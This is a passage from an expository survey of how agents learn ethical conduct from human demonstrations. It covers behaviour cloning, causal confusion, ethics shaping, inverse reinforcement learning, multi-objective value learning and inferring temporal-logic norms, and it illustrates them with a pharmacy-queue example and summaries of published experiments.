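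Robot engineers often have the policy choose several actions at a time, which improves its performance. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), errors can compound as 2^T over T steps if the policy looks only at the present state. If it accurately predicts chunks of k actions, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k). With T = 20 and k = 5, the factor drops from about a million to about 1,300.

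Random slips make a demonstrator harder to learn from, even when her intentions are perfect. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner trained to match what the demonstrator would do without her slips. If she slips on a fraction η of steps and each visit has T steps, the number of recorded visits the learner needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T. With a 5% slip rate and 100 steps, this factor is about 170, because only about one visit in 170 is free of slips. With a 20% slip rate, it is about five billion. If the learner can ask the same fallible demonstrator about its own attempts, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with T.

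In tests on language models doing modular addition and school mathematics, asking worked clearly better than copying once the teacher was noisy. The theory covers random slips, such as those of the clumsy customer with the shopping bags, but not the lapses of a weak-willed customer, which all go in the same direction.

An agent that copies a demonstrator might also do better to stop than to guess. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that abandon a task partway through when conditions differ from those in training. If a robot ended up beside the queue, standing still and asking a member of staff would be both polite and statistically sound.

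### Queueing only when someone is looking

Suppose an exemplary customer makes 100 recorded visits to a pharmacy. On 60 of them there is a line, the pharmacist is watching it, and she joins the back. On the other 40 there is no line, the pharmacist has turned to the shelves, and she walks up to the counter. "Queue if there is a line" predicts all 100 actions, and so does "queue if the pharmacist is looking". An agent that copies her by learning the second rule will walk to the front of a line of five people if the pharmacist turns away.

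This is causal confusion, in which a copier relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, report that such a copier typically has low error on recorded data but then performs poorly in use. In the pharmacy, the copier's behaviour looks just like hypocrisy, although the customer was no hypocrite. Another thousand visits of the same two kinds would not help, but a single visit in which the pharmacist looks away from a line and the customer still queues would.

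Past behaviour can also mislead an agent. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with agents that learn to repeat their previous action because demonstrators usually do. For example, people in a queue stand still nearly all the time, so a robot that always repeats its last action can predict their behaviour very well but will never start moving towards the counter once it has stopped.

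*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which identified the general problem, proposed training a policy that can work with many guesses about which features matter, then testing those guesses in the environment. It validated this approach only in simplified settings. Pfrommer and colleagues instead change the starting conditions, which in the pharmacy would mean asking the pharmacist to turn round before the customer comes in. They tested their method on two small control problems.

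Neither approach has solved the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form of it has so far needed its own fix, and that the general remedy, asking the demonstrator again, takes much more effort. It calls these problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Rewarding what most people do

An agent that already has a task needs to copy only people's ethical conduct, not everything they do. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) let the designer write a reward for the task alone. They then add a bonus or penalty based on how people behave in the same states, whatever those people are doing. They assume that most people act ethically most of the time.

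The adjustment depends on D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from people's:

- If people take an action with a probability below a low threshold τₙ, and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent loses cₙD points for it.
- If people take an action with a probability above a high threshold τₚ, and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent gains cₚD points for it.
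- In all other cases nothing changes.

Suppose people push in on 2% of visits, the robot does so on 90%, and τₙ is 5%. D is then about 3.2, so with cₙ = 2 the robot loses 6.4 points for pushing in, more than the 4 it gains by saving time. But the penalty shrinks as the robot pushes in less often. Once it does so on only 10% of visits, D is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.17, so the designer has to choose cₙ carefully.

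Wu and Lin tried the method in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, with 16 babies in the way, five of them crying. It gets 20 points for the milk and loses one per step. This reward does not depend on the babies. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It comforted more than the simulated people did, because they reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot learned to plan a route.

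The other two simulations use a motorway. In one, people steer around injured cats, and in the other they pick up elderly people stranded in traffic. The agent learned to do the same in each, with little change in the number of collisions. The two tasks are almost the same apart from the human data, so the agent's different behaviour in each is good evidence that the data shaped it.

Wu and Lin's work is weaker evidence about ethics. They generated all the human behaviour with a program that followed ethical rules they had written, so the experiments could not test whether most people behave well. The method would not have penalised dropping a handbill in the littered hospital garage, because doing so was far too common there. It could also penalise a robot for paying for medicine in coins, because few customers do. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints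 from Demonstrations*, object that the method is likely to find many constraints that are not real, and that a designer has to tune its thresholds and penalties by hand.

### Pac-Man spares the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, gave an agent demonstrations of one kind of good conduct, leaving the ghosts alone in *Pac-Man*. Players eat dots in a maze and avoid ghosts, but after swallowing a special capsule they can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The demonstrations came from a program that played well and had been trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. The researchers made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games.

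The agent used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the demonstrator cared about dots, ghosts, winning and losing, rather than copying its moves directly. Its estimate put a strongly negative weight on eating ghosts. The agent then trained one policy on these estimates and another on the game's ordinary score. A third component, the orchestrator, chose between the two policies at every step. A number λ between 0 and 1 set how much weight the demonstrated conduct had relative to the score.

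Over 100 games, the score-maximising policy averaged 1,675.86 points and the policy learned from the demonstrations averaged 1,268.52. The learned policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game, and a player who eats none can score at most 1,370. The combined agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values, it played for points until it swallowed a capsule, followed the demonstrated conduct while the ghosts were edible, then returned to playing for points.

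An agent can take its restraint from demonstrators and its skill from elsewhere, and an onlooker can see which policy controls it at each moment. But the researchers had told the agent which four things might matter, including ghosts eaten. The agent learned from the demonstrations what the demonstrator avoided, but whether it avoided the same thing depended on λ, which the designer chose. Glazier and colleagues add that no one can use the method to extract the constraint or transfer it to another setting.

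Calling this conduct ethical is also generous. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) has to assume that Pac-Man is ethical insofar as he does not eat ghosts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) instead gave a Pac-Man agent explicit norms based on an idea of benevolence. The agent behaved just as it did under a plain ban on eating ghosts, so an observer could not have told which of the two it was following.

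### What exemplary people seldom show

Wu and Lin's milk-fetching robot could not apologise to a baby because its four actions were all movements. Giving it a way to apologise would not have been enough, because exemplary people seldom do wrong, and the better they are, the less they show of what to do afterwards. Suppose an exemplar accidentally pushes in on one visit in 1,000 and apologises each time. A robot that copies her imperfectly and pushes in on one visit in 50 needs to apologise twenty times as often as she did, but has only one example in 1,000 visits to learn from.

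A demonstrator's behaviour reveals even less about temptation. Aristotle distinguished the temperate person, who has no wrong desires to resist, from the self-controlled person, who has them and resists. Both stand in line, so recordings of them look alike. If the robot's reward is still higher for jumping the queue, the robot needs to learn how people resist that temptation, for example by leaving home early enough not to be in a hurry. A temperate customer does not need such methods and will not demonstrate them.

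Foster and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a single situation would reveal which of two policies the demonstrator follows, but she never enters it. Neither plain copying nor DAgger can use that situation. A learner that deliberately entered it could identify her policy almost immediately. In moral life, deliberately entering such a situation might mean wronging somebody to find out what a good person does next.

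Real exemplars have faults, and some are admirable partly for how they made amends. A learner could also ask an exemplar what she would do if she had pushed in, though she would be predicting her behaviour rather than reporting it. Another option is to vary the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain copying avoids severe compounding of errors when the demonstrator's data are sufficiently spread out and her actions bring the system back under control. In a pharmacy, a researcher could collect such data by jostling the exemplar past two people in the queue and recording how she steps back and what she says to them. The same method could not decently be used for a serious wrong such as betraying a friend, because the researcher would have to arrange the betrayal.

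## Can an agent infer the values behind what people do?

An agent that knew what an exemplar cares about could predict that she would step back if jostled out of the queue, without having seen it happen. It could also predict her behaviour in places where nobody has recorded her. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to provide that knowledge by finding a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour.

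Kasenberg's blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) gives two advantages of inferring values over copying behavior. The agent may never see a demonstration of the situation it is in, and it may be unable to perform the demonstrator's actions, as when a robot on wheels watches a person on legs. Writing the reward by hand is also difficult. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng point out that drivers constantly trade off speed, following distance and pedestrian safety. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors.

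### From behaviour back to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assume that the observed behaviour is optimal and ask which reward functions would make it so.

Label the actions so that the demonstrator takes action a₁ in every state. Let Pₐ be the table of probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state, R the list of rewards for the states, and γ the discount factor. If she carries on as she does now, the total reward she can expect from each state is V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her behaviour is optimal exactly when

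(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0 for every other action a

In every state, her action must lead to next states that are on average at least as good as those any other action leads to. In the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

Since R is the only unknown, these are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly, but they have too many solutions. If every reward is zero, V is zero too, and the condition holds for any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) explain two additions. A cap on the rewards is necessary because doubling them all would otherwise double the separation, and a penalty on non-zero rewards favours simple explanations. Both are sensible, but they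 reflect a mathematical preference for certain explanations, and nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports them.

### Why perfect behaviour leaves the reward open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch wrote in 2021 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward, so the ambiguity does not come from the demonstrator's mistakes.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a customer gets 3 points for joining the line and loses them when she leaves it, however she leaves. None of her choices would change, so a robot that wrongly inferred that she likes joining lines would still behave as she does. Doubling all her rewards wouldn't change her choices either.

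The harmful cases are those in which different rewards lead to the same behavior in the pharmacy but different behavior elsewhere. In the town where customers queue because they like to chat, a dislike of passing people and a liking for company explain the customers' behavior equally well. At a row of silent ticket machines, only a robot that had learned the dislike of passing people would wait its turn.

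More varied observations help, but more of the same do not. Cao and his co-authors study demonstrators who choose with some randomness, and show that observing them act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. In a simpler example, a perfectly rational customer loses a point for each minute she waits. If she queues when pushing in would save 30 minutes, but pushes in when it would save 40, her penalty for pushing in is between 30 and 40 points. The robot can learn this limit only because she sometimes pushes in, so it couldn't learn one from an exemplar who never would.

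### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng's method does not require the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer lists in advance, such as minutes waited and people passed. One can then calculate any policy's feature expectations μ, the average discounted total of each feature. The policy's expected reward is w · μ, the sum of these totals after each is multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

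Suppose four people are ahead of each customer, and customers queue on 90% of visits and push in on the rest. Leaving out discounting, they wait 4.6 minutes and pass 0.4 people per visit on average. A robot with the same two averages does exactly as well as they do by their own standards, even if it never finds out what those standards are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches such a policy as follows:

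1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The agent can then mix the policies it has collected, picking one at random at the start of each visit, so that its averages come close to the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With two features and γ = 0.9, a visit can earn at most 10 points, and about 1,750 recorded visits are enough to get within 1 point of the demonstrator with 95% probability.

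The guarantee has limited moral value because it applies only to the demonstrator's own reward function. A robot that matches the customers' averages also passes 0.4 people per visit. If the demonstrator is the ill-intentioned customer, the algorithm guarantees that the robot will serve his purposes nearly as well as he does.

### Better options are exponentially more likely

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that matches the demonstrator's averages and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of that randomness. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole course of action ζ is then

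P(ζ) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f lists the feature totals of ζ, θ is the list of weights, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Courses of action with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point makes one about 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, the learner raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts, lowers it in the opposite case, and repeats this until the two agree.

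In the pharmacy, let the reward be w times honesty minus the minutes waited, where honesty is 1 for queueing and 0 for pushing in. Queueing then scores w − 5 and pushing in scores −1. Under the exponential formula, the difference, w − 4, equals the log-odds of queueing, ln(P(queue)/P(push in)). If customers queue 90% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so w is about 6.2. If they queue 30% of the time, the log-odds are about −0.8, so w is about 3.2.

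Even the customers who usually push in turn out to value honesty. They would give up 3.2 minutes for it, but here queuing takes 4 minutes longer than pushing in. The model predicts that these customers would queue about 90% of the time if the queue took two minutes and pushing in saved only one. An agent that had only learned to copy them, by pushing in on 70% of visits, could not make that prediction.

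The estimates depend on how closely we assume people's choices follow their rewards. If customers were half as responsive as the formula assumes, queueing 90% of the time would give w = 8.4 and queueing 30% of the time would give 2.3. Systematic biases, such as weakness of will, would distort the figures further. If customers always queued, w would have no upper limit, because every increase would fit the record slightly better. The robot therefore learns more about how much someone cares when that person occasionally fails to queue.

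A robot that maximises one of these rewards also behaves more extremely than the people it learned from. With w = 6.2, queueing scores 1.2 and pushing in scores −1, so the robot always queues, which is better than its demonstrators behaved. With w = 3.2, queueing scores −1.8, so the robot always pushes in, which is worse than they behaved.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs had covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The model used 22 features of a route, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. Its most likely route between the start and end of a new trip shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The best rival IRL method reached 77.7%. This is good evidence that the method can predict real people's choices on a large map, though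 it does not show why they choose as they do. Ziebart and two co-authors later extended the approach to deal properly with actions whose results are uncertain. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called that version the most popular formulation of IRL.

### Predicting a want and adopting it

Once the robot has estimated that w = 3.2, it can predict that seven in ten customers will push in, or it can adopt 3.2 as its own weight and push in itself. Russell has long insisted that predicting what a person wants is different from coming to want it oneself. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make the coffee, but it need not want coffee itself.

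IRL only estimates a reward function. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm then has the agent pursue it, which is reasonable when the demonstrator is a skilled driver and the agent's job is to drive. When the person observed is bad, pursuing the estimated reward is a mistake, but the agent can still use it to predict what the person will do. If the robot infers that the ill-intentioned customer puts no weight on honesty, it can predict that he will usually push in when doing so saves him several minutes, and it can alert the pharmacist.

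Russell's distinction doesn't settle what the robot should aim for. If it aims only to help whoever it is dealing with, it will help this customer push in. Counting everyone's wants equally doesn't settle whether it should help him, because the total wait stays the same. If four people are ahead of him and each customer takes a minute to serve, he gains four minutes and each of the others loses one. The objection to pushing in is that it is unfair. To learn that, the robot would have to learn what people want from one another as well as for themselves, or get a standard of fairness from somewhere else.

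### Rescuing workers from a burning warehouse

Researchers often give an agent an ordinary goal and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn the values that should restrain or supplement it. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated a burning warehouse. The agent earned points for time spent on one square, which might represent fighting the fire, and nothing for rescuing the lost workers wandering the building. Peschl supplied ten human demonstrations of going after the workers and ignoring the square.

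He used a method called adversarial IRL, which needs no list of features. One neural network learns to tell the demonstrators' moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its moves harder to tell apart. The first network contains a score f for each move, and this becomes the learned reward. At each step, the agent's objective was

λ(f − ln π) + (1 − λ)r₀

where r₀ is the reward for the original goal, π is the probability that the agent gave to its own move, and λ sets how much the demonstrated conduct counts. The −ln π term keeps the agent's behaviour varied. With λ = 0.1, the agent rescued workers and also spent time on its square.

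Ten demonstrations were enough to teach the agent a concern for saving people that its goal left out, without anyone writing it into the reward. But the warehouse was a small grid with only one moral concern, and Peschl chose λ himself. He also assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent and expected the learned rewards to be inaccurate if they were not.

### Learning altruism from two groups of players

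Values also differ between groups of people. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in, much as a child does. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each player made onion soup for points in a kitchen next to a computer-controlled cook, which had to walk much further for onions and sometimes called for help. The player could pass it an onion but lost cooking time.

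In the first one-minute round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but it was less than half the typical spread within each group, so many White players shared more than many Latino players. In the second round, players swapped sides, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round, while the rest hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was significant only in the first round. If one minute with a generous partner can change how much people share, first-round sharing is a weak measure of a lasting cultural value.

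Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to estimate a reward function for each group. The agent trained on Latino players put more value on the other cook having an onion, and it kept a stronger preference for sharing in six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers also tested the two reward functions in a different task, where an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each step. Both the donor and the recipient had unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino players again donated more often, and both trained agents tended to give more when they were well off and the other agent had run out of money.

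This shows how a value can carry over to a task that looks quite different, which copying the players' moves could not achieve. However, the researchers linked the two tasks by hand, deciding that "the other agent has an onion" was a case of "the other agent has the resource". They also did not ask any people to play the donation game, and they acknowledge that the agents would be culturally misaligned if Latino and White players did not differ there as the agents did. Players in the cooking game also gave up no money by being generous.

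The method would learn a community's prejudices as readily as its generosity. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the agent learns from and what it does, to block discrimination and illegal behaviour. Those filters would need a standard that does not come from the community's behaviour. Using the results also risks stereotyping, for example if an agent treats a Latino customer according to the Latino average.

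### When demonstrators' values conflict

Suppose the robot watches equal numbers of visits from the customers who queue 90% of the time and the customers who queue 30% of the time, and pools them in one record. Together they queue 60% of the time, which gives w = 4.4, a value that describes neither group. Because this is just above 4, a robot that maximises this reward always queues. But that result depends on the mix of customers it happened to watch. If the stricter customers made fewer than a third of the visits, w would fall below 4 and the robot would always push in.

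*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using adversarial IRL to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator's record. It rescales these functions so that none dominates because of its units, then trains the agent on a weighted sum of them. From time to time, the agent shows one person two of its own attempts and asks which is better. If the weighted rewards of the two attempts differ by 2.2 points, the method predicts a 90% chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring one, using the same exponential formula as in the pharmacy example. Each answer makes some weights more plausible and others less so, and the agent picks pairs whose comparison should rule out the most weights.

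The researchers first tested MORAL in an emergency like the one in the warehouse, with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. One program provided 50 demonstrations of saving as many people as possible. Another answered the agent's questions, ranking outcomes first by the number of people saved and then by the time spent on the fire. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learns one reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people after 1,000 questions, but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. It had neither the demonstrations nor the ready-made reward for fighting the fire, so the comparison favours MORAL.

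In the second test, the agent delivered packages on a larger grid. One demonstrator helped people in need, the other cleaned dirty tiles, and both avoided stepping on vases. The agent did not have time to do everything, so delivering, helping and cleaning now conflicted. The researchers asked for many different balances between the three, and the agent mostly came close to the one requested. It broke more vases as deliveries were given more weight, because the delivery reward did not account for vases.

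A further test left out the delivery reward and had the judge always prefer the attempt that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on. Both learned rewards penalised breaking vases and their weights could not be negative, so no combination of them could favour it. A malicious judge therefore cannot reverse a value that all the demonstrators share. This protection disappears if even one demonstrator likes breaking vases, so choosing the demonstrators matters at least as much as choosing the judge.

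When the demonstrators disagree, the judge decides. MORAL makes it easy for someone to choose between helping and cleaning, but it doesn't determine who that should be or which choice is right. All the demonstrators and judges in these tests were programs. When a tenth of the judges' answers were random, the agent's balance between helping and cleaning was noticeably further from the one requested.

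Some apparent conflicts between norms are differences in context. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom but need not when it enters the kitchen. Their model learns a separate reward for each norm and a function that sets how much each one counts in the present context. In the pharmacy, the same customer might wait patiently for shampoo but push in for an inhaler. Giving honesty one fixed weight would make her seem to care only moderately about it. The model accounts only for the present situation, but some norms depend on what happened earlier. For example, the duty to pay rent depends on whether one has already paid it.

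When people's values really do conflict, a learner can try to describe each group separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people in a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Its algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best explain their choices, re-estimates each group's weights, and repeats both steps.

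They applied it to 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights agreed with 80.7% of the choices, and it put almost all the weight on comfort, as if nobody cared about time or money. Three groups raised the figure to 84.5%:

| Group | Approximate number of travellers | Main weight |
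|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 on comfort |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 on time, 0.26 on comfort |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 on cost |

The overall improvement is modest, but it matters for the 126 or so travellers whose priorities the single set of weights did not reflect. The differences between the groups may not be differences in values, however. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and an employee whose company pays for the ticket may well care more about price on holiday. The weight on comfort is also uncertain, because the researchers let the model determine which route was more comfortable in 28% of the comparisons. The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement too, since the algorithm always used as many as it was allowed.

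In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of decisions and train one policy for each group. They have people compare whole courses of action, both overall and for each value, because they consider it risky to learn values from behaviour alone. A reward learned that way might identify the best conduct but fail to rank everything else. For example, a robot that has only seen people queue could learn that queueing is best. If it then ended up at the counter by mistake, it could still not know whether being served or blocking the way was worse.

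A separate policy for each group works well for train journeys, because one traveller can take the cheap route while another takes the comfortable one. But customers in a pharmacy share a single line, so if some think a feverish man should go first and others think he should wait his turn, the pharmacist cannot follow both views.

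## Can an agent infer explicit rules from behaviour?

Pharmacies use a rule to decide who goes first, such as serving people in order of arrival. A robot that worked out the rule by watching could state it, and people could correct the robot if it had the rule wrong. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that people expect an agent to account for its actions. A robot in a queue might describe the behaviour it has learned, give the purpose of that behaviour or cite the norm that governs queues, but it can't cite the norm if it has inferred only a reward function.

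Arnold and his colleagues also describe a shop that sells a trinket for $30 to an agent that values it at $60. The agent loses 100 points if it is caught stealing. If a dollar counts as a point and the agent keeps the trinket either way, stealing scores higher than buying when the chance of getting caught is below about 30%. An IRL learner that watches such agents will learn to steal. A learner that looks for rules would do no better, because "always leave with the trinket" fits the thieves' behaviour well. But a person who read that rule could see what was wrong with it and delete it.

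### Rules about time

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the customer is at the counter". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators:

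- **X p**: p is true at the next step.
- **G p**: p is true now and at every later step.
- **F p**: p is true now or at some later step.
- **p U q**: q is true now or becomes true later, and p is true at every step until then.

The rule about turns could be written as G(arrived → (¬atCounter U myTurn)), meaning that whenever a customer arrives, they stay away from the counter until their turn comes. Even this simple formula is flawed, because U requires the turn to come eventually, so a customer who is still waiting patiently when the pharmacy closes has broken the rule.

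The learner also needs a measure of how badly someone breaks a rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the violation cost, which is the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from the record to make it satisfy the formula, with each deleted step t weighted by γᵗ so that later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a customer who arrives at step 0 and stands at the counter out of turn at step 3 has a violation cost of 0.9³, or about 0.73. However long he stays there, his violation cost never exceeds 1, because deleting his arrival at step 0, which has a weight of 1, makes the rule irrelevant. In later work, Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that the seriousness of breaking a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the breach lasts.

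Customers satisfy countless formulas that are not norms, such as "nobody walks through the wall". The learner therefore scores each formula by taking the violation cost of the observed behaviour and subtracting the violation cost for an agent that acts at random. The formula about the wall scores zero, because a random agent can't walk through walls either. A random agent would often break the rule about turns, so that rule gets a negative score, which is better. The learner also prefers formulas with fewer symbols. Its search program keeps a population of 100 formulas, and recombines and alters the better ones for 50 generations. It returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

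Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on two small problems, with 20 runs each. In the first, the demonstrator always tried to bring about a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of working. When the learner scored formulas by what happened, 18 runs produced a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it scored them by what the demonstrator did, all 20 runs found the correct formula, "always be in the good state". A system that learns people's norms should therefore consider what they attempt, since even a conscientious person can fail.

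In the second problem, a robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", with breaks to recharge. The search never returned this rule, because a shorter formula, "at every step, the room is clean or will be later", fitted the record slightly better. It also returned "the room is always clean", which is even shorter but fitted less well. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that both formulas lead to the same behaviour as the original rule. That is true in their simulated room, but if somebody else offered to sweep the floor, only a robot with one of the shorter rules could accept. Inferred rules are therefore ambiguous in much the same way as inferred rewards. The search was also slow. When it scored actions, it took about nine hours on average for a problem with 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that IRL could handle both problems and would probably be faster.

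The method also assumes that a norm can be written as a short formula. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people who share a culture generally agree on which behaviour fits an implicit norm, but cannot state a consistent rule behind their judgements. A learner might find a formula that fits most of their behaviour, but these people could not confirm that it was the rule they followed.

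### A care robot and a patient's consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare norm inference with IRL, using a robot that cares for a patient. At each step, there is a 10% chance that the patient gives consent and a 10% chance that the patient withdraws it. Otherwise the patient gives no signal, and the last signal still stands. The robot must provide care while consent stands and must not provide it after the patient withdraws consent:

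G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

In each of 500 trials, a program that followed this norm demonstrated it in 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and an agent then acted on that reward for 30 more such trajectories. In every trial, the agent was wrong in 30% to 70% of steps, compared with about 50% for a coin toss, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

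Kasenberg and his co-authors explain that the right action depends on the last signal, which may have come many steps ago, whereas the best policy for an ordinary reward function depends only on the present state. That is a difficulty for many norms, but it does not explain this result, because the robot's state includes whether it gave care at the previous step. The robot could follow the norm by obeying each signal and otherwise repeating its last action, and a simple copier could learn to do so.

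The IRL agent failed because its reward depended only on the state, not on the action taken there. The patient's signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so the robot's choice affects only whether the next state includes care. The robot therefore prefers care in every state or in none, and either preference is wrong about half the time. A reward that depended on both state and action would have avoided this. The paper's argument would hold if the robot gave care only at mealtimes, because its last action would then no longer show whether consent was in force.

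### "Add it to the state"

Kasenberg and his co-authors agree that IRL would work if the designer added the patient's current consent to the state, but they argue that nobody knows in advance which facts about the past a norm will depend on. Knowing that would be almost the same as knowing the norm. The designer cannot include the whole past either, because the agent would then never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned.

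A third possibility, used in norm inference, is for the learner to add to the state whatever each norm requires. A computer can convert any formula in temporal logic into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of the relevant past. For the consent norm, the automaton needs to store little more than whether the last signal gave or withdrew consent. Kasenberg and his co-authors acknowledge that a neural network with memory might do the same job, though it would be harder to inspect.

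This is a good reply to anyone who expects IRL to learn norms without help, but norm inference needs help too. Someone must tell the learner to track the statements "consent given" and "consent withdrawn", and a designer who knows to do that already knows much of the norm. Kasenberg and his co-authors accept this point and note that IRL also needs a list of features. They don't report running norm inference on the consent problem. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. The norm's formula has 15 symbols, while those the search returned in the vacuuming test had two to five, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length.

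### Demonstrators without rules, and rules that conflict

Kasenberg and his co-authors tested how a learner that looks for rules performs when the demonstrator has none. They used a four-by-four grid and gave each cell a random reward. The demonstrator maximised its reward, and the learner inferred formulas from the demonstrator's movements and then followed them. In many of the 50 trials, the learner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This is not too surprising, because an agent rewarded for being in certain cells tends to settle in a good one, and "always be in this cell" describes that behaviour well.

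The paper compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This clearly has some merit as a way of predicting behaviour, but it is riskier as a way of learning right and wrong, because the learner will find a "norm" even when demonstrators are only doing what benefits them. In the town where customers queue because they like to chat, the learner would infer a rule about queueing that nobody holds.

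People who follow rules sometimes have to break one to keep another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give each norm a weight, and their agent minimises the weighted sum of violation costs. The learner infers the weights from what a demonstrator does when norms conflict. They tested the method on a three-by-three grid where the agent starts in the bottom-left cell. One norm requires it to be in the top-left cell, and another requires it to avoid the bad cell in between. Because one move in five goes astray, passing close to the bad cell is also risky.

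| Weight on avoiding the bad cell ÷ weight on reaching the good one | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes round through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round by the far side |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good cell |

The learner watched one demonstrator from each range for ten runs of ten steps. In the first three cases, its estimate fell in the right range and it behaved exactly as the demonstrator did. It could not recover the exact weights, since every ratio within a range produces the same behaviour. When the demonstrator's ratio was 3, for example, the learner's estimate was about 2.1. In the fourth case, the learner partly mistook giving up the good cell for wanting to avoid it. It therefore gave some weight to a decoy norm of staying out of that cell, and behaved wrongly in some places.

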